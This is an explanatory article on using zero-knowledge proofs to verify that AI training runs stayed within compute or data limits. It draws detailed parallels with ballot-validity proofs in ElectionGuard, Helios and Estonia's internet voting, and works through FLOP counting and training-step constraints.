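# Can zero-knowledge proofs show that an AI training run stayed within a compute or data limit?

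## Training limits, secret ballots and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have used such proofs in electronic voting. A voter encrypts a ballot and attaches a proof that the vote is a permitted one, and anyone can check the proof without learning the vote. Researchers in AI governance have asked whether an AI developer could similarly prove that training stayed within a limit on computing or data while keeping the model and the data secret. They disagree about how practical this is. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, judged cryptographic methods too inefficient for large training runs and proposed monitoring the chips instead. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that a deployable proof of concept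 could exist within about 36 months.

### What a training limit counts

A language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the program uses to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the weights to make these predictions more accurate. The developer cuts a large body of text into tokens, fragments about four characters long in English, and feeds them to the model in batches. For each batch, the model predicts each next token in a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and an update rule shifts all the weights slightly. Each such update is a training step. A training run is a long chain of steps, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one.

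The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored to limited precision. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that is still standard. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes four more. Hence:

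training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because its makers published the figures. The Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the rule gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the total the team reported. Most of the run used batches of 16 million tokens, so a typical step took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the team planned its training schedule over 1.2 million steps. With 16,384 chips each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, as they did for part of the run, a step would take about six seconds and the whole run a little over two months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, some 26 times Llama's total, according to EconoTimes'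 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The rule is rough because it leaves out the operations that compare each token with the other tokens in the same passage, and the number of these grows with the length of the passage. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, gives a longer formula that includes them. With Llama's dimensions and passages of 8,192 tokens, they add about 8 per cent to the count. A compute limit therefore has to specify the method of counting as well as the number.

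### Why developers report and do not show

Several laws already impose duties based on how much compute was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets it at 10^26, as the law firm Orrick explained in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York uses the same figure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. The laws differ in what they count towards the total. A developer may exceed these thresholds but then takes on extra duties, so it might want to prove that a model stayed below them. Under a stricter law or a treaty, the same figure could be an outright cap.

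Developers report these figures themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the developer choose how to estimate the figure, so long as the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

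The Commission can itself request information and evaluate the model, and since August 2026 it can impose fines. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering public bodies to verify it. But these legal powers do not provide a technical method for verifying training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that none yet exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

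Developers have good reasons to refuse the obvious check, which is to give an inspector the weights, the data and the code. The weights are the product, and a thief who copies them has the model. At two bytes per weight, those of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The choice of training data and of settings such as the size of each update is also a trade secret, and Shavit lists weights, data and settings as things that a monitoring system must not leak. Garg, Goel and colleagues observe in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that companies may not want to reveal a model even to their auditors, and that an auditor paid by the company it audits is a weak guarantee for everyone else. The problem is harder between rival states, because even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal something of strategic value.

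### The parts of a zero-knowledge proof

A *commitment* is a short public value that fixes secret data without revealing it. Cryptographers often make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Suppose a voter wants to fix a vote of 1 today and reveal it next week. She picks a long random number, hashes it together with her vote, and publishes the result. She cannot later claim that she voted 0, because she would need a second input with the same hash. The random number keeps her vote secret. Without it, anyone could hash 0 and 1 and see which result matches the one she published.

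A *Merkle root* is a commitment to a long list that lets the owner reveal single entries for others to check. To commit to eight documents, the owner hashes each one with its own random number, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. To reveal the fifth document, she shows it with its random number and three other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. For a billion documents, thirty other hashes are enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish, before training starts, one short value that commits it to the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.

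Every proof involves a *statement*, the public claim, and a *witness*, the secret values that make it true. Garg and colleagues write the prover's claim as "I know w" such that f(w) = x, where the function f and its output x are public and w is the witness. For the voter, the statement could be that her commitment contains a 0 or a 1, and the witness would be her vote and the random number.

A well-known game with two balls illustrates what a zero-knowledge proof must achieve. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times.

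*Completeness* means that an honest prover convinces the checker of a true statement. If the colours differ, Anna answers correctly every time. *Soundness* means that the checker accepts a false statement only with a stated small probability. If the balls have the same colour, Anna can only guess, and she will guess right twenty times in a row in about one game in a million. *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Ben never finds out which ball is red. He learns nothing else either, because he knows when he swapped the balls and could have written the whole list of questions and right answers himself.

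For the same reason, Ben's list would convince nobody else. A *non-interactive proof* avoids this weakness because it is a single message that anyone can check later. A voter can attach one to her encrypted ballot, and an observer who took no part in the election can check it years afterwards. The Fiat–Shamir transform makes many question-and-answer proofs non-interactive by replacing the checker's random question with a hash.

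### What a ballot and a training limit have in common

Consider a ballot on which a voter may approve up to three of ten candidates. The hidden values are ten numbers, v₁ to v₁₀. The public rule is that each of them is 0 or 1 and that

v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀ ≤ 3.

Now consider a training run of T steps. The hidden values are the batches of data and the weights before and after every step. The public rule is that each set of weights follows from the previous set and its batch by a stated update, and that the costs of the steps, c₁ to c_T, satisfy

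c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ L,

where L is the limit. In both cases every entry must be of a permitted kind and the total must not exceed a published number. A ballot proof shows that a hidden value obeys a public rule, and a training limit is a public rule about hidden values. A limit on data takes the same form. The rule might be that the batches contain no more than a certain number of tokens, or that every document in them belongs to a list of licensed works whose Merkle root is public.

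Garg and colleagues point out that f can be any function, including the training of a model, so in theory the method extends beyond votes. Applied to training, it gives a *proof of training*, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model results from running a stated procedure on committed data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. The public sees short digests, the budgets and confirmation that the run met the stated policy, while the training examples and all intermediate calculations stay hidden. If the developer skips an update or draws more than the permitted quota from some source, the proof fails except with negligible probability. Such a scheme is about as close to a ballot proof as training has come.

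### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "the run stayed within the limit" contains three claims, and a developer could cheat on each separately. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and each step uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP, as in most of the Llama run.

The *validity claim* is that the declared record follows the rules and its total is within the limit. A developer who records 300,000 steps but counts the cost of only 200,000 makes a false validity claim, because the recorded steps total 1.2 × 10^25, not the declared 8 × 10^24. This is the claim that has the form of the ballot rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues express it as a running counter. The proof for each step adds that step's cost to the previous total and shows that the new total does not exceed a maximum published in advance.

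The *origin claim* is that the declared record describes the training run that produced this model. A developer could train a small model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a large one with 4 × 10^25, then submit the small model's record as the large one's. The record would be accurate and its total below the limit, but it would describe the wrong model. A record might also describe a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who supplies all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". They therefore want the developer to prove a first training step on randomly chosen data, and want an independent witness to the traffic between the machines.

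The *exclusivity claim* is that no computing or data outside the declared record went into the model. The claim would be false if a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on an unrecorded run, then started the declared run from the resulting weights and trained for another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The declared steps would be correct and would lead to the final model, but the record would omit most of the computing. The record would similarly omit computing if a large undeclared model generated the training text.

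Exclusivity is a claim that something did not happen, so the evidence for it has to cover more than one run. Shavit proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did, and combines this with tracking chips through the supply chain so that all of them are counted. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in hours of chip time. Elections similarly need an electoral roll to make sure that nobody casts two ballots, because the proof on a ballot shows only that the ballot is valid.

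## How a voter proves that an encrypted ballot is valid

The rule for a valid ballot is about as simple as a validity rule can be. Most systems prove that a ballot follows it with a design that goes back to work by Cohen and Fischer in 1985 and by Cramer, Gennaro and Schoenmakers in 1997. ElectionGuard, a free set of software tools that Microsoft started in 2018, builds on both. Election officials have used it in public elections in Wisconsin, California, Idaho, Utah and Maryland. The example below follows the formulas in *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024), with numbers small enough to check by hand. In a real election, the voter's device or the scanner that reads her paper ballot does the arithmetic.

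### An encryption that adds up

All multiplication is modulo a prime number p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p is kept. In the example p is 23, so 2 × 16 = 32 becomes 9. The powers of g = 2 repeat every q = 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1 becomes 1, so 2^12 is the same as 2^1. In ElectionGuard p has 4,096 bits and q has 256. With numbers of that size, a computer can quickly raise g to a secret exponent, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent from the result. With p = 23, anyone can find it by trial.

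The officials who hold the decryption key, whom ElectionGuard calls guardians, choose a secret number s and publish K = g^s. Here s = 3 and K = 8. To encrypt a vote v, the device picks a random number r and computes two values:

α = g^r and β = K^(r + v)

A vote of 1 with randomness 2 gives α = 2^2 = 4 and β = 8^3 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23. The encrypted vote, or ciphertext, is (4, 6).

Anyone who knows s can decrypt the ballot. Raising α to the power s gives K^r, which here is 4^3 = 64, or 18 modulo 23. Dividing β by K^r leaves K^v. Here β is 6, and 6 ÷ 18 is 8 because 18 × 8 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Since 8 is K^1, the vote was 1. Without s or r, an observer cannot tell whether β contains an extra factor of K. This scheme relies on the security of ElGamal encryption, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The version used here is called "exponential" ElGamal because the vote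 is in the exponent.

Putting the vote in the exponent lets officials count votes without decrypting individual ballots. Suppose a second voter encrypts 0 with randomness 4, which gives (16, 2), and a third encrypts 1 with randomness 6, which gives (18, 12). Multiplying the three ciphertexts entry by entry gives (2, 6). Multiplication adds the exponents, so this product encrypts the sum of the votes. To decrypt it, the guardians compute 2^3 = 8 and then 6 ÷ 8 = 18. Since 18 = 8^2, the tally is 2. Finding the exponent stays easy in a real election because the tally cannot exceed the number of votes cast.

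Encryption hides the value of each ballot, so a voter could add five votes by encrypting 5 or subtract five by encrypting −5. Once officials have multiplied that ciphertext into the encrypted total, nobody can detect the cheating. Each ballot therefore needs a proof that it is valid before officials include it.

### Proving "0 or 1" without revealing which

The voter has to prove that the ciphertext (4, 6), under the public key 8, hides a 0 or a 1. This statement has two branches, and she has to show that at least one of them is true:

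- Zero branch: for some r, α = g^r and β = K^r.
- One branch: for some r, α = g^r and β ÷ K = K^r.

Each branch is a claim that two numbers have the same hidden exponent. In the example, β ÷ K is 18. Since 4 = 2^2 and 18 = 8^2, the branch for a vote of one is true with r = 2. The branch for a vote of zero is false, because β would have to equal 8^2, which is 18, but β is 6.

A protocol by the cryptographers David Chaum and Torben Pedersen proves a claim of this form. The prover picks a fresh random number u and first sends g^u and K^u. The checker replies with a random number c, the challenge. The prover answers with z = u − c × r, modulo q. The checker then multiplies g^z by α^c, which should give g^u because the exponents add up to u − cr + cr = u. The same calculation with K in place of g and β (or β ÷ K) in place of α should give K^u.

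The answer z reveals nothing about r as long as u stays secret. But a prover who could answer two different challenges after the same first message must know r, since anyone could calculate r from the two answers. For example, if u = 7 and r = 2, the answer to challenge 6 is 7 − 12 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, and the answer to challenge 7 is 7 − 14 = −7, or 4 modulo 11. The answers differ by 2 and the challenges by 1, and dividing 2 by 1 gives r. The device must never use the same u twice, because that could reveal r.

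A prover can fake a false branch only if she knows its challenge in advance and can build her first message to suit it. In the two-branch proof, the checker issues a single challenge c, and the prover splits it into c₀ for the zero branch and c₁ for the one branch, which must add up to c. She can choose one part beforehand, but c then determines the other, so she can fake only one branch.

In the example the voter's device picks u₀ = 5, u₁ = 7 and, for the false zero branch, c₀ = 3. The first messages are:

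- Zero branch: 2^5 = 9 and 8^(5 + 3) = 4
- One branch: 2^7 = 13 and 8^7 = 12

The voter fakes the zero branch by adding 3 to its exponent. This cancels the error from the vote of 1 only if the challenge is 3.

Suppose the overall challenge turns out to be c = 9. Then c₁ = 9 − 3 = 6. The responses are z₀ = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, and z₁ = 7 − 6 × 2 = −5, which is 6. The published proof consists of the four numbers c₀ = 3, c₁ = 6, z₀ = 10 and z₁ = 6. A checker rebuilds the first messages from them, modulo 23:

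- Zero branch: 2^10 × 4^3 = 12 × 18 = 9, and 8^10 × 6^3 = 3 × 9 = 4
- One branch: 2^6 × 4^6 = 18 × 2 = 13, and 8^6 × 18^6 = 13 × 8 = 12

All four values match, and 3 + 6 = 9, so both branches pass. The four numbers don't show which branch the device faked. If the vote had been 0, the device would have faked the branch for 1, and the proof would have looked just as random.

If a voter encrypts a 2, both branches are false, so she has to fix both c₀ and c₁ before she learns c. They then add up to c only by luck, with a chance of 1 in 11 in the example and about 1 in 2^256 in ElectionGuard.

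So far a live checker has supplied the challenge, as Ben did with the coloured balls. In ElectionGuard, the device uses the Fiat–Shamir transform to compute the challenge c as a hash of the ciphertext, the first messages and an identifier for the ballot. The device cannot choose the hash, because any change to the input produces an unpredictable new one. But it can retry in private, so the chance that a hash lets an invalid proof pass must be far smaller than would be acceptable with a live checker.

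### From one choice to a whole ballot

On a ballot with ten candidates, the device makes ten ciphertexts and ten such proofs. It must also show that the voter approved no more than three candidates. Multiplying the ten ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of her choices, and the device knows the randomness in this product because it knows the ten random numbers. It can therefore prove that the product encrypts 0, 1, 2 or 3, using four branches instead of two. Benaloh and colleagues call this a range proof, and it also works for elections in which voters score each candidate.

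The ballot needs both kinds of proof. With only the sum proof, a voter could give 5 votes to one candidate and −2 to another and stay within the limit of three. She could approve all ten candidates if the ballot had only the individual proofs.

ElectionGuard's *Structure and Processes* describes an older way to prove that a ballot is within the selection limit. The device added dummy options and ticked enough of them to bring every ballot's total to exactly the limit. It could then prove that one fixed sum without revealing how many real choices the voter had made. Version 2.0 of the specification replaced the dummies with range proofs, and according to ElectionGuard's release notes, the proofs became more than 90 per cent smaller overall.

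When voting closes, observers and officials check the proofs, and the officials multiply the valid encrypted ballots together. A minimum number of guardians then decrypt the totals, each using a share of the key, so nobody ever assembles the whole key. They attach another Chaum–Pedersen proof, this one showing that they decrypted correctly. Even if all the guardians conspired with the election administrator, they could not produce a passing proof of a false tally. They could, however, decrypt individual votes, so ballot secrecy depends on the guardians' honesty.

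### What a ballot proof costs

The slowest operation is exponentiation with large numbers. Each 0-or-1 proof takes four exponentiations, one for each number in the first messages. The usual form of the encryption, with g^v in place of K^v, would take five. The proof consists of four 256-bit numbers, or 1,024 bits, while the ciphertext takes 8,192. For the ten-candidate ballot, the ten individual proofs and a four-branch sum proof take about 1.5 kilobytes, and the ciphertexts take about 10 kilobytes. The device repeatedly raises the same two numbers, g and K, to new powers, so it can prepare tables of their powers in advance. Benaloh and colleagues measured encryption up to 8.6 times faster with such tables.

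These proofs require little computation partly because cryptographers designed them for one narrow kind of statement. A general-purpose proof system is closer to what a proof of training would need, because it accepts any calculation that can be written as a list of constraints (simple equations between numbers). In *ZK-SNARKs for Ballot Validity*, Huber, Küsters and colleagues tested how well one such system, Groth16, handles ballots encrypted with exponential ElGamal.

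Groth16 requires a setup for each type of statement, which produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. Anyone who manipulates the setup may be able to prove false statements, so Huber and colleagues recommend that several parties carry it out jointly before the election. On an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, a voter could prove in under 30 seconds that she had correctly encrypted 50 numbers. Voters would download the proving key, which was about a gigabyte, once with the software. Each proof was smaller than a kilobyte and took about 7 milliseconds to check, whatever the voting rule. At that speed, one desktop could check a million ballots in about two hours.

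Huber and colleagues also tried more complicated rules. In one invented system, "Line-Vote", voters answer yes or no to a list of options, and all the yes votes must form an unbroken run. In another, the votes for one candidate had to equal the product of the votes for two others. Such rules barely changed the proving time, because encryption accounts for nearly all the constraints. Encrypting one number takes two exponentiations with a long random exponent, at 5,084 constraints each. Fifty numbers therefore need more than 500,000 constraints, which take about 23 seconds at the speed they report. The rule that a voter may choose one of 50 candidates adds only 51 constraints, one for each entry and one for the sum, and Line-Vote needs 100.

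The exception was Condorcet elections, in which the voter ranks the candidates and the ballot records the result of every pairwise comparison, so 25 candidates require 625 ciphertexts. Checking that the comparisons form a consistent ranking takes about 2.5 seconds, but encrypting them would take nearly five minutes by the same arithmetic. With ten candidates, more than most real Condorcet elections have, the whole proof takes less than a minute.

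General-purpose proofs are practical for voting because a ballot is tiny. The rule for a valid ballot involves a few dozen small numbers, and nearly all the work goes into showing that the ciphertexts match them. In a proof of training, the rule itself involves an enormous calculation.

### What happens when the hash leaves something out

The two-branch proof is sound only if the prover fixes the statement before she learns the challenge. A live checker ensures this by issuing the challenge after receiving the encrypted ballot. When a hash generates the challenge instead, the statement must be part of the hash's input. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) distinguished the weak form of the Fiat–Shamir transform, which hashes only the prover's first message, from the strong form, which also hashes the statement. It showed that Helios, an online voting system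 that a Belgian university had used to elect its president, relied on the weak form.

A false branch has only one challenge that the prover can answer, and that challenge depends on both the first message and the statement. Corrupt election authorities could therefore prepare the first messages for both branches, compute the hash, and only then choose the election key so that the two answerable challenges added up to the hash. With one voter's help, they could cast a ballot containing any number of votes for a candidate, with a proof that looked like any other. Voters could also disguise a copy of someone else's encrypted ballot and cast it as their own, which threatened ballot secrecy.

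Bernhard and colleagues ran their attacks successfully on the current version of Helios. The false key depends on the hash of one particular proof, so the authorities could forge only one ciphertext per election. The danger was greatest where voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. In the two best-known Helios elections, voters could choose only a limited number, and the ballot also needed a proof of the sum. The manipulation that was still possible could not have changed the result of either election.

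Seven years later, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported the same kind of mistake in the proof of correct decryption in a system that Swiss Post and Scytl had developed for Swiss elections. To decrypt a ciphertext (α, β), a server computes the factor α^s, divides β by it and proves that the factor is correct. The system's hash covered the public key, the claimed factor and the first message, but not α.

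The small numbers from the ballot above are enough to forge such a proof. A dishonest operator who knows the secret key 3 claims that the factor is 12 and prepares the first message (9, 13), where 9 is 2^5. Suppose the hash is again 9. In this version of the protocol the response is 5 + 9 × 3 = 32, or 10 modulo 11. The checker will test two equations:

2^10 = 9 × 8^9 and α^10 = 13 × 12^9

Both sides of the equation on the left equal 12. The operator can still choose α in the equation on the right, because the hash did not depend on it, and α = 4 makes both sides equal to 6, so the proof passes. But the true factor for α = 4 is 18, as in the decryption above. With the false factor of 12, the ballot (4, 6) decrypts to 6 ÷ 12 = 12 = 8^7, which is seven votes instead of one.

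In the real system, the forged result would almost certainly have been a meaningless number, so an attacker could have destroyed votes but probably not replaced them. The attacker also needed to know the random numbers used by the targeted voters' devices. Invalid votes would have appeared in the count and raised suspicion, but the formal verification would still have passed. Swiss Post had not confirmed the finding when Lewis and colleagues published it.

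Two of their other observations bear on how much a mathematical proof of security justifies trusting a proof system. The system's written security analysis contained an apparently correct version of the decryption proof, but the programmers had implemented a different one. The same code library included an either-or proof whose checker never tested whether the separate challenges added up to the overall challenge. Without that test, a prover can fake every branch. According to Scytl, no active voting system used that either-or proof.

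Hashing the complete statement and its context fixes this problem with almost no extra computation. ElectionGuard does this with a chain of hashes. The first covers p, q, g and the number of guardians. The next adds the election's rules and list of candidates, another adds the public keys, and the last adds a random identifier for the ballot. Every validity proof on the ballot includes the last hash in its challenge, so a proof copied from another election or another ballot fails. For Helios, Bernhard and colleagues showed that the strong transform, together with a check for repeated ciphertexts, protects ballot secrecy. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, also notes that the original scheme fails its definition of secrecy and proves that a corrected variant meets it.

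### What the election supplies

Estonia has held legally binding elections over the internet since 2005 without requiring voters to prove that their ballots are valid. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to the official election site Valimised.ee. Kraavi and Willemson describe the safeguards the system uses instead in *Proving vote correctness in the IVXV internet voting system*. Voters digitally sign their encrypted ballots, and a server checks the signature and the voter's eligibility. After voting ends, officials remove the signatures, then shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots. At least five of nine key holders must then cooperate to decrypt them. Auditors examine the process, and zero-knowledge proofs cover other steps, including the decryption.

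Estonia can manage without ballot proofs because it decrypts the shuffled ballots one by one, so officials can see and reject an invalid one. In ElectionGuard, an invalid ballot would disappear into the total. If Estonia published invalid ballots, someone who wanted to stop a voter from voting could order her to submit a particular meaningless number and then look for it in the results. Estonia therefore does not publish them, and outsiders have to trust an auditor to confirm that officials discarded only invalid ballots. The problem was theoretical until the 2024 European Parliament elections, when an invalid ballot reached decryption for the first time. Kraavi and Willemson propose adding a validity proof of about 1.6 kilobytes, which their prototype made on a laptop in less than a fifth of a second.

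Such a proof would leave other disputes open. ERR's *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting* reports a claim that insiders could insert new ballots while officials separate valid votes from those that voters have since replaced. The State Electoral Office answered that auditors had checked this step by hand and had used a special application for it in 2024. *Testing for Trust* (Treier, 2026) develops a check that every ballot entering this stage either comes out of it or appears on a list of ballots excluded for a permitted reason. In November 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court blocked voting by phone in the 2027 parliamentary election for a reason that no proof about a ballot's contents could have addressed. Voters would have had to get the app from Google's and Apple's stores, under terms that Estonian law does not govern (Daily Baltic, *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027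 parliamentary elections*, 2026).

ElectionGuard also depends on safeguards outside the proof. A corrupted device could encrypt a vote for the wrong candidate and attach a valid proof, because that vote is also permitted. The device therefore has to commit to the encrypted ballot by issuing a short code before it knows whether the voter will cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the officials or the device reveal what the ciphertexts contain, and she starts again with a new ballot. Challenges will eventually expose a device that cheats regularly.

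The rules come from a public file, the election manifest, which lists the contests, the options and the number of choices allowed in each contest. Officials fix the manifest before voting starts, and every ballot proof refers to it through the chain of hashes, so a voter can't later claim a different limit.

A voter roll determines who may vote. ElectionGuard lets observers verify how many ballots the officials counted, but not where the ballots came from. In the United States, the list of people who voted is usually public, so observers can compare its length with the number of ballots and look for invented names. Benaloh and colleagues warn that where the list is secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether insiders have added ballots.

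The proof can cover part of this check. In *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a design for voting by phone, the voter proves that her secret identity number is on a list whose Merkle root is public. She also publishes a hash of that number combined with the election's name. A second vote would produce the same hash, so the system would reject it. Somebody outside the proof still has to decide who belongs on the list.

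Finally, everyone must see the same public record of encrypted ballots. A voter can look up her code there, and anyone can multiply the listed ciphertexts and compare the result with the announced tally. Only ballots in this record count, so the election authority doesn't need to check whether a voter has encrypted extra ballots with valid proofs at home. But a training run can improve the model even if it is never recorded.

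## What such a proof can state about a training run

A general-purpose proof system can prove statements about a training run only after someone writes the run as mathematical constraints. The smallest possible model shows how this works.

### One training step as four equations

Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying its input x by a single weight w. The weight is 3, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer y = 10. The model predicts 6, so the error is −4. Training calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The update rule multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, here 1/8, and subtracts the result from the weight, so the weight rises from 3 to 5 and the model now predicts 10.

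With a for the prediction, e for the error, g for the gradient and w′ for the new weight, the step becomes four constraints:

- a = w · x, or 6 = 3 × 2
- e = a − y, or −4 = 6 − 10
- g = 2 · x · e, or −16 = 2 × 2 × (−4)
- 8(w − w′) = g, or 8 × (3 − 5) = −16

The last constraint is the update rule multiplied by 8 to remove the fraction, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime.

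The checker sees the four equations and commitments to the old weight, the training example and the new weight. The numbers themselves are the witness. If the developer commits to a new weight of 6 instead of 5, the last equation holds only if the gradient is −24. That requires an error of −6, and so a correct answer of 12. But the developer has already committed to an example whose answer is 10, so no set of numbers satisfies all four equations.

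Most steps also involve rounding. If the input were 3 instead of 2, the gradient would be −6 and the new weight 3.75. A computer that stores weights in tenths holds the old weight as 30 and has to round the increase of 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 to 8. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express rounding as a constraint. To show that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies a remainder r such that

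2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

Here a is 60 and c is 8, so the left side is 128. The answer 8 leaves a remainder of 0 and passes. The answer 7 would leave 16 and the answer 9 would leave −16, both out of range. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues always rounded down, the accuracy of their image classifiers fell by up to 11 percentage points, so a statement about training has to specify the rounding rule as well as the formula.

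Other operations can be translated similarly. The number c is the larger of a and b if (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and neither c − a nor c − b is negative. The equation requires c to equal a or b, just as v(v − 1) = 0 requires a ballot v to be 0 or 1. For exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Such proofs usually replace the chips' floating-point numbers with whole numbers on a fixed scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof is then about a different calculation from the one the chips performed. They propose constraints that reproduce the chips' own arithmetic by treating each number's sign, exponent and digits separately.

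### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the next example pairs the input 1 with the answer 9. The same four equations take the weight from 5 to 6. The proof also has to show that this step started from the 5 that the previous step produced. Otherwise the developer could start the step from any weight, including one from a longer, undeclared run. Using the same commitment for one step's output and the next step's input prevents this.

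For a run of T steps, the developer claims to know a procedure, a dataset and a sequence of weights w₀ to w_T that meet four conditions:

- The procedure, the dataset and the starting weights w₀ match commitments that the developer published before training.
- The batch for each step consists of the entries of the dataset that the procedure selects for that step.
- For every step t, applying the procedure's update rule to w_(t−1) and the batch gives w_t.
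- The final weights w_T match the commitment to the finished model.

In the training relation for a language model, the "weights" must also include the state that the update rule stores between steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as a function of the old weights, the gradient, the learning rate and this stored state. Common update rules keep running averages of past gradients in it, and a developer who could alter those averages between steps could steer the weights.

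The idea of proving such a relation in zero knowledge goes back to *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues). In that version, the checker receives commitments to the model and the dataset, and public settings such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. The commitments can be reused in later proofs. For example, a user could ask for a proof that an answer came from the committed model, which would show that the developer had not trained one model and deployed another.

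The proof must show that the developer *knows* a suitable dataset, because showing that one exists proves very little. Some commitments hide their contents so well that any dataset would match with the right random number, so a matching dataset always exists. *ZKBoost* (2026), which defines a proof of training for a method that combines many decision trees, therefore requires that anyone who can produce a valid proof know the dataset and the model derived from it.

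Without the condition on batches, a developer could commit to a large, varied dataset and train on a hand-picked hundredth of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derive every batch from the committed dataset and a committed random seed, and they warn that the proof does not cover any source of randomness missing from the declared procedure. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues take the order of the examples from a public source of random numbers, which also prevents the developer from trying seeds until one gives a convenient order.

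### A running total for computing

The number of operations in a step does not depend on the values of the weights. Multiplying a table of m × k numbers by a table of k × n numbers takes about 2 · m · k · n operations, whatever the numbers are. One of the weight tables in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. Running 2,048 tokens through it takes

2 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP.

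The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to compute the gradients for these weights and one to pass the error back to the layer below. The total is 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP, or six operations per weight per token, which matches the rule of thumb.

The cost of a step therefore follows from the declared architecture and the batch size. With F for the total so far, the running counter of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues becomes:

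F_t = F_(t−1) + c_t and F_t ≤ L

The checking program calculates each step's compute, c_t, from the committed architecture, so the developer cannot enter its own figure. At Llama's 4 × 10^19 FLOP per step, a limit of 10^25 FLOP allows 250,000 steps, and the proof for the next step fails.

In their design the running total is public. A developer that wants to hide it can use the same kind of range proof as a ballot, adapted to larger numbers. The ballot proof for "at most three" had one branch for each permitted sum, but 10^25 branches would be too many to write out. The prover instead writes the difference L − F in binary and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. If the limit is 10 and the total is 6, the difference is 4, or 0100 in four binary digits. If the total were 12, the difference would be −2. The arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit number, so −2 would become a number too large for four binary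 digits, and the proof would fail.

A limit of 10^25 takes 84 digits to write in binary. If each digit were encrypted and proved to be 0 or 1 using ElectionGuard's methods, the encrypted digits and proofs would take up about 97 kilobytes.

Checking the limit thus takes little computation, but any developer can write down 8 × 10^24 and prove that it is less than 10^25. Showing that the number belongs to a real training run takes far more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the addition and the comparison need fewer than 100 constraints per step. Checking a training step of Llama's size needs about 26 trillion constraints, even if the checker tests only a sample of the results.

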